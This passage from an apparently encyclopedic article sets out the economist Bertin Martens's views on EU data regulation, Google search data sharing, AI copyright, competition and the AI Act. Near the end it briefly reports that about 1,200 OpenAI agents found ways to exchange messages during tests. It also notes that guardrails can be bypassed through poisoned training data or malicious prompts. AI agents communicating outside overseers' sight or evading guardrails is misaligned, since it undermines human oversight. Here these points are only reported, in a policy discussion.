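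Bruegel had a budget of €6.07 million for 2022, and its main funding came from the EU, member contributions and grants, according to LobbyFacts, a database on lobbying in the EU. In June 2024 its members included 17 EU countries, the UK, international companies, central banks and public financial institutions, according to Sizzltek's copy of the Wikipedia article *Bruegel (think tank)*.

Bruegel's fellows disclose their outside interests on a yearly form, and Martens's Bruegel profile links to his. Fellows report their academic, political, national and commercial commitments and the financial impact of these, as another fellow's form shows (Papadia, 2026, *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests*). The form covers only the fellow's own commitments, not the companies that fund Bruegel.

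### Judging the EU's data laws

At Bruegel, Martens moved from open questions to judging particular laws. *Are new EU data market regulations coherent and efficient?* (2023) compares how far the European Health Data Space, the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) enable the re-use and aggregation of data, and whether they deal with failures in its supply. *Using data as a production factor* (January 2025) adds the GDPR and proposes changes.

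#### Health data

The health data law came closest to his ideal. It requires a common format so that a patient's records can move between doctors, and it creates pools of health data for research. Researchers pay only the marginal cost of access and processing, and the body that runs the pool does not profit from it. Martens wanted the EU to use this as a model for other industries. He criticised a plan by farmers' organisations for an agricultural data space that would give farmers exclusive control and keep their data separate from the EU's existing large databases on farm subsidies.

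The obvious objection is privacy, because health data are so personal. Martens pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when people refused to share their health status even though doing so would have helped the public health response. The final law lets patients opt out of having their data used for research, which protects them but can make the pooled data less representative. The law may also be a poor model for industry, because hospitals keep records to treat patients, whereas some companies might collect less data if they had to give it away. The law entered into force in March 2025, and most of its main rules on exchange and re-use apply from March 2029.

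#### The Data Act

The Data Act has applied since September 2025. It requires manufacturers of connected devices to give users free, real-time access to the data their devices generate, and to pass it to another company if the user asks. Martens supported this but objected to the conditions. The manufacturer can charge the other company for the data, so users may pay twice, once when they buy the device and again through the price of the new service. That company is also barred from using the data to design a competing device.

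The Data Act also bars users from sending the data to the platforms that the DMA designates as gatekeepers, which include Google and Apple. It therefore excludes the companies that Martens and Mueller-Langer had thought best placed to help independent garages. The ban has a purpose, since these companies already hold more data than anyone else, but Martens thought it prevented useful combinations of data.

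He proposed abolishing the charges and restrictions and extending the law from devices to services. He also wanted the EU to reject exclusive ownership of data and treat data as a commons created jointly by several parties. This position is much firmer than the 2017 paper's, although the Data Act was too new in January 2025 to provide evidence of its effects. The legal scholar Kim calls the dispute an "access-incentives stalemate", because wide access to device data can conflict with protecting incentives to innovate.

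#### The DMA and the GDPR

The DMA requires gatekeepers to give businesses access to the data from their own activity on the platform. Martens wanted to add data on how shoppers move between competing products, using techniques that protect privacy, such as those behind the in situ proposal. The DMA also forbids a platform that sells its own products from using data its competitors do not have. He thought this ban wasted useful information and would have preferred the platform to share the data with all sellers. However, sellers who can observe one another closely may also find it easier to keep prices high.

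His main complaint about the GDPR was that people cannot use their rights in practice. They do not read consent notices, and companies can take up to three months to transfer data. He proposed real-time transfers and consent notices that software could read and answer according to each person's preferences. He acknowledged that economists have no credible estimate of what privacy is worth. Without one, it is hard to know whether a data service that the GDPR prevents would have left people better or worse off.

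### Google search

The DMA also requires Google to give competing search engines data on what people search for and which results they click on, at a fair and non-discriminatory price. Google handles about 90% of searches. More users give it more data, which improves its results and attracts more users. In *What should be done about Google’s quasi-monopoly in search?* (2023), Martens accepted that sharing data could break this cycle but warned that it might also make search worse. His 2024 journal article also dealt with this trade-off between competition and consumer welfare.

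He worried that search data would become fragmented. Suppose Google's share fell to 60%, four competitors had 10% each, and only Google had to share its data (these figures are also invented). Google could then learn from 60% of all searches and each competitor from 70%, whereas Google learns from about 90% today. According to the studies he reviewed, the loss would matter most for rare searches, where every additional user helps. He therefore proposed that all search engines, regardless of size, share data with one another so that each could learn from every search. But this would also give Google its competitors' data, and a small company would have less reason to improve its service if Google could immediately learn from its users.

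Privacy makes the problem harder, because rare searches are also the most likely to identify someone. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, and included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land's article on the Commission's later decision, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), this and a second filter removed more than 90% of distinct searches. A full quarterly dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Only one company had bought a licence, and it had taken just a small sample.

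#### Competition from AI

In 2023 Martens also asked whether AI would make forced sharing unnecessary. Developers train chatbots on text before anyone uses them, so a chatbot does not need many users to become good. He thought competing chatbots might displace a search monopoly under certain conditions, although they were expensive to train, depended on an index of the web and made mistakes. In a summary for Bruegel's *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?*, he wrote that chatbots and search engines complement each other and that the sharing duty might still be useful.

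His December 2025 paper, *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising*, extended the question to advertising. Search leads people to websites, where they see the advertisements that pay for much of the web. AI answers draw on those websites but make it less necessary to visit them. The European Parliament's research service reported the same month that users increasingly stop clicking through to websites (EPRS, 2025). Martens wrote that AI was now weakening Google's position, while forced sharing had produced no tangible results. He suggested that competition authorities might need to rethink their approach. He also qualified his earlier argument, since AI companies that collect user data or draw on search data could come to benefit from the same cycle as Google.

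The Commission responded to the lack of results by making the sharing duty stricter. On 16 July 2026 it told Google in detail how to comply and allowed providers of AI chatbots with search functions to receive the data, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. PPC Land reports that the Commission found that Google's own chatbots were better than others at finding web content because they could use Google Search data. This finding supports Martens's 2025 qualification more than his original view that chatbots do not depend on user data. The Commission also rejected Google's privacy filter and based the price on what sharing costs Google. It did not adopt Martens's proposal for mutual sharing, as the duty to share still applies only to Google.

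Google said its security team needed less than two hours to link searches to named people under the rules the Commission first proposed. The Commission revised those rules before its final decision, and relies on contracts and audits as well as anonymisation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had commented on the proposal in May. In a letter for the board, its chair Talus (2026) welcomed the Commission's efforts but warned that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases. She also asked the Commission to monitor how the measures worked in practice.

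Licensing under the new rules starts in January 2027, so it is too early to say whether they will help competitors. The search engine DuckDuckGo has already objected that licensees must pass external audits while nobody outside Google checks Google's figures on costs and filtering (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US court has ordered Google to share a much narrower set of search data, and that case is on appeal.

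## Current work on AI: copyright, competition and EU policy

Martens began publishing on AI at the JRC in 2018. RePEc lists two working papers from that year, one on how data access rules affect machine learning and one, with Songül Tolan, reviewing research on AI's impact on employment, incomes and growth. He returned to both subjects at Bruegel after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers wanted books, articles, pictures and music to train their models, so access to data became largely a matter of copyright. He now approached growth by asking whether AI would earn enough to cover its costs.

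### The text and data mining opt-out

Developers copy works when they train a model, and copying normally requires the copyright holder's permission. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Anyone with legal access to a work may copy it for this purpose, even commercially, unless the copyright holder has opted out. A holder who opts out can refuse permission or charge a fee. Many websites opt out through their terms of service or a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should not copy.

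The AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. The duties cover every model offered in the EU, including those trained elsewhere. A code of practice adds detail. According to *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025), developers should obey robots.txt files and reduce the risk that a model memorises and reproduces protected works. They should also ensure that opting out of AI training does not make a website harder to find in search engines.

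### The case for weaker protection

In *Economic arguments in favour of reducing copyright protection* (2024), Martens argued that the opt-out protects copyright holders too much. Copyright gives authors an exclusive right so that free copying does not remove their incentive to invest in new work, but it also reduces the number of people who can use the work. In AI lab TL;DR's podcast interview *The Economics of GenAI & Copyright*, he said that both too much and too little protection hamper innovation.

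In Martens's view, the opt-out does not add to authors' incentive to create, because free use for training does not reduce sales to consumers. The opt-out only strengthens their bargaining position, and any fees they obtain are a windfall. As in his music downloading study, the conclusion depends largely on whether unpaid copying displaces sales.

Licensing also leaves developers with less training data, which makes their models worse, and both sides spend money negotiating a price for which there is no objective benchmark. Large companies can afford the fees, but start-ups cannot and may have to leave the market. Since companies throughout the economy use AI, Martens expected the damage to growth to extend far beyond the media. He wanted the EU to abolish the opt-out for AI training, or at least weaken it in the guidelines for the AI Act.

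Suppose a photo agency earns €10 million a year from its archive, and a developer would gain €1 million by training on it (the figures are invented). If training is free, the agency still earns €10 million and the developer gains €1 million. If the developer pays a €600,000 fee, the agency earns that much extra from photographs it had already taken to sell to others. If negotiating would cost more than €1 million, they make no deal and the €1 million gain is lost.

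Martens saw no need for copyright on AI outputs either. A model can produce another picture at almost no cost, so nobody needs an exclusive right to recover the expense, and pirates have little reason to copy existing pictures. Writing elaborate prompts does take human effort, and he thought the prompts themselves could qualify for copyright like any other text. Where a work combines human and machine contributions, he expected the copyright on the human part to extend to the rest in practice.

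In its *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs*, the association COMMUNIA also opposes such rights. However, courts that want to protect only the human contribution to a work must first identify it. Cooper and colleagues point out that no available tool can do this reliably, and that artists who keep honest records of their use of AI lose rights as a result.

### The case for licensing and payment

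Copyright holders dispute the claim that training AI on their work for free leaves their sales unchanged. A model trained on the agency's archive can produce pictures that customers buy instead of the agency's own. The legal scholars Pasquale and Sun (2024) argue that AI companies may displace creative workers by using work without paying for it, and warn that this could destabilise the supply of knowledge on which AI relies. If the agency's sales fell from €10 million to €7 million, it might commission fewer photographs, and later models would have less new material to learn from.

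Copyright holders also object to a rule that treats silence as consent. As *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* explains, some opt-outs work only on websites the creator controls, but a photographer's picture may also appear in an advertisement on another site, and a composer's song in somebody else's video. Even an explicit objection can fail. When the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, which compiles image datasets for AI training, LAION replied that his opt-out was not machine-readable, according to SAA, a society of audiovisual authors.

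Creators can also reasonably ask whether it is fair that developers pay for engineers, chips and electricity but not for the creative work they also need. Some official advice supports them. According to PC Gamer, *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study by the legal scholar N. Lucchi for the European Parliament, proposes replacing the opt-out with an opt-in, the opposite of what Martens wants. The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO (2025), takes a more moderate position. It wants simpler ways to opt out, along with licensing and mediation services, so that creators receive proper payment and developers of all sizes can still obtain data.

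### Facts and values in the copyright dispute

Martens's argument is strongest on the cost of individual licences. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of 2 billion images listed by LAION, in which ten website domains accounted for only 23% of the total. Deals with a few large publishers would therefore leave out most of the material. The same study found that images with licence information differed in content and technical quality from those whose owners had opted out. A model trained only on licensed images could therefore give a distorted picture of the world.

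This does not rule out payment by other means. Senftleben's *Win-Win* (2025) proposes removing copyright obstacles to training while still ensuring that authors are paid. Martens's objection that any price would be arbitrary is also open to challenge. *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), written by economists for the European Parliament, calculates an optimal licence fee from estimates of AI's economic value and of how the flow of new works would change. This fee provides a benchmark, though it is only as reliable as those estimates.

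Martens has been sceptical of collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates for many creators at once. In a September 2025 Bruegel analysis, reprinted in World Commerce Review as *The EU is still caught in an AI copyright bind*, he argued that the organisation would still have to track each work's use and put a value on it, and that national organisations would set their own rules and prices, which would divide the EU market.

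He had opposed the planned code of practice because he thought it would continue to restrict access to training data unnecessarily. By September, according to Bruegel's summary, he thought changes to its copyright requirements would keep AI growing for now but create new problems. His article with Cooper and others identifies one of them. Publishers and regulators want to let search engines collect web pages but keep AI bots out, even though search engines and AI answer services are becoming more alike. This makes it slower and more expensive for people to find information.

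The same article is more favourable to creators than his 2024 paper. It acknowledges that publishers may stop investing in good content if readers rely on AI summaries, and calls for creators to be "fairly compensated". One option it discusses is to pay royalties where a work's author can be identified and put the remaining money into a fund for small publishers. With four co-authors, the article may be a compromise, but its concern about summaries weakens the assumption that AI leaves the market for original works intact.

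Better data could settle how many sales AI displaces, but some of the dispute would remain. Martens judges copyright by its effect on society as a whole, so he would see no reason for payment if researchers proved that training had no effect on sales or on the number of new works. Many creators would still claim a share of the profits from models that could not exist without their work. Martens acknowledges this moral claim but thinks that meeting it would reduce social welfare.

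In 2024 Martens wrote that if US courts accepted training as fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, the effect would be much the same as abolishing the opt-out. In 2025 two judges accepted this defence from Anthropic and Meta, which had trained models on books. The judge in the Anthropic case also found that the company had infringed copyright when it first downloaded the books, and the case led to a $1.5 billion payment. The judge in the Meta case said that training on protected works would generally be illegal and that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

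### Competition between AI developers

Martens also treats copyright as a competition problem, since large companies can pay licence fees more easily. *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (July 2024) looked for other barriers, from the supply of chips to access to customers. The market seemed competitive, with hundreds of large models, about two thirds of them open for anyone to use, but the best models were mostly closed. Training a model also cost the same however many people later used it. This favoured companies with large cloud computing businesses and many existing customers.

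Start-ups responded by forming partnerships with these companies, OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with both Amazon and Google. The start-ups got computing power and a route to customers, and the larger companies got access to the start-ups' models. The partners also competed with each other, a mixture economists call "co-opetition". Competition authorities suspected that the large companies were using these deals to control their rivals, but Martens noted that several investigations had found no clear proof.

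Martens thought regulators had few good remedies. Chips, unlike data, are rival goods, and he saw no fair way to ration them. Governments could not afford to build enough computing capacity. If training costs kept rising, he expected that even the largest companies might eventually have to share computing facilities under agreed rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still among the leading AI developers in late 2026. This fits Martens's view that start-ups could stay at the frontier through partnerships, but it cannot show whether the two companies would have stayed there without partnerships.

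### Investment and productivity

In October 2024 Martens, in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, asked how long costs could keep rising. Training a leading model had cost about $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million by 2024. He used an estimate that the cost grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year. Starting from about $100 million at the end of 2023, a factor of 2.5 gives roughly his figure for 2030:

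$100 million × 2.5⁷ ≈ $61 billion

Over seven years, raising the growth factor from 2.4 to 2.6 increases the result from $46 billion to $80 billion. Continuing the trend to 2035 gives nearly $6 trillion for a single model, which Martens found implausible. He used the calculation to show that the trend had to end unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

He estimated that productivity in advanced economies would have to grow by 3% a year to sustain the trend to 2030. Other economists' estimates of AI's contribution ranged from 0.5% to nearly 10%. His summary gives these as annual rates, but the main text describes the 0.5% as a total for the next decade. If the higher figure is also a total, it amounts to about 1% a year, far below the 3% required. ING's *AI Monthly* also described a jump to 3% as unlikely in the near term.

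Martens warned that investment might dry up, as it had in earlier "AI winters". This had not happened in the euro area by March 2026, when Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, reported rapid adoption by companies and workers and rising digital investment, though the forecast for 2030 remains open. Adoption may not raise productivity immediately, because companies often have to reorganise their work first. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace, but for a different reason. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to give safety research time to catch up.

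Costs might also rise more slowly than the trend suggests. In 2024 Martens mentioned more efficient algorithms and smaller models as ways to reduce them. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to this possibility in early 2025 with a strong open model and a low reported training cost. *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (Martens, 2025) examined the previous half year of innovations and their economic implications for companies and policymakers. Cheaper training lowers the main barrier to newcomers in his 2024 analysis. But if leading companies spend the savings on larger models, the cost of staying at the frontier can still rise.

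### Prospering below the frontier

The EU attracted only 6% of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, according to *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier*, World Commerce Review's reprint of Martens's October 2024 brief on EU strategy. Policymakers wanted to catch up by expanding Europe's network of public supercomputers. In the brief's summary, Martens objected that these machines were unsuitable for AI models and that the EU could not afford to match the largest American data centres. Europe also lacked large cloud companies, enough private investment and businesses that could sell a leading model to enough customers.

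He advised the EU to promote smaller, specialised models and applications that build on existing ones. These cost much less, and companies in many industries could use them to raise productivity. He had similarly criticised Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness for putting too much emphasis on hardware and telecoms.

Later research supports this advice, provided that countries adopt enough AI themselves. In simulations by Yıldırım (2026), countries gained from foreign progress in AI through cheaper imports, but those that adopted too little AI risked losing competitiveness in the industries most exposed to it. This makes adoption the weak point of the strategy. ING's outlook for 2026, *Europe lags and regulation shifts*, described European companies as behind in both using and developing AI. Lane's finding of rapid adoption is compatible with this, since companies can catch up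 quickly from a low starting point.

The strategy also depends on access to other countries' models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US export-control directive in mid-2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. In October a Bruegel commentary suggested that Chinese restrictions on foreign use of AI models could show Europe that it needed to develop more of its own. A European company that has already downloaded the open models it builds on is less exposed, but it may still lose access to later versions.

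### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Martens's strategy also depended on how the EU applied the AI Act. In March 2024, shortly before the Act's final approval, he described it in *The European Union AI Act* as essentially a product safety law. Such a law suits a product with one purpose, because regulators can assess the risks of that use, but a general-purpose model has almost unlimited uses. The Act also left many details to later guidelines, which created uncertainty and high compliance costs, especially for small companies. He did not reject the law outright, but thought its success would depend on those guidelines.

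Martens also questioned the EU AI Act's use of computing power to identify the riskiest models, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations during training. Smaller models escape the strictest duties, but they are often less accurate and not necessarily safer. He wrote that no available model had reached the threshold, although in a note he gave an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

His most lasting criticism was that regulators cannot assess risk by looking at one model at a time, since models increasingly interact with apps, plug-ins and other platforms. In September 2026, Fortunato made a similar point about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had found ways to exchange messages during tests. Fortunato compared the Act to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when regulators examined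 individual banks rather than the whole system. Martens was thinking mainly of commercial apps and who is responsible for them, but his objection also applies to agents.

Martens doubted that the guardrails developers build into AI models were secure. People could get around them by manipulating training data or hiding malicious code in ready-made prompts, and he considered open models more vulnerable. He also asked whose values developers should use when aligning models with human values. Price discrimination, for example, can help customers or exploit them, so a rule that always allows it or always bans it will sometimes be wrong. These comments do not address catastrophic risks such as losing control of AI, but in October 2024 he wrote that an AI able to outperform people in every respect was still far away, if it was possible at all.

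In December 2025 Martens criticised the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's plan to simplify its digital rules. According to Bruegel's summary, he thought it would introduce new inconsistencies and fall far short of the reform that digital services needed. His Bruegel profile also lists a January 2026 podcast on simplifying the rules, and events in the following weeks on privacy consent and on AI in cybersecurity and defence.

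The Omnibus amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, starting on 2 December 2026. The delay gives the Commission more time to write guidelines and companies more time to prepare. But companies that sell high-risk systems will also wait longer to learn how regulators apply the rules, and Martens had asked the EU in 2024 to keep the period of uncertainty as short as possible.
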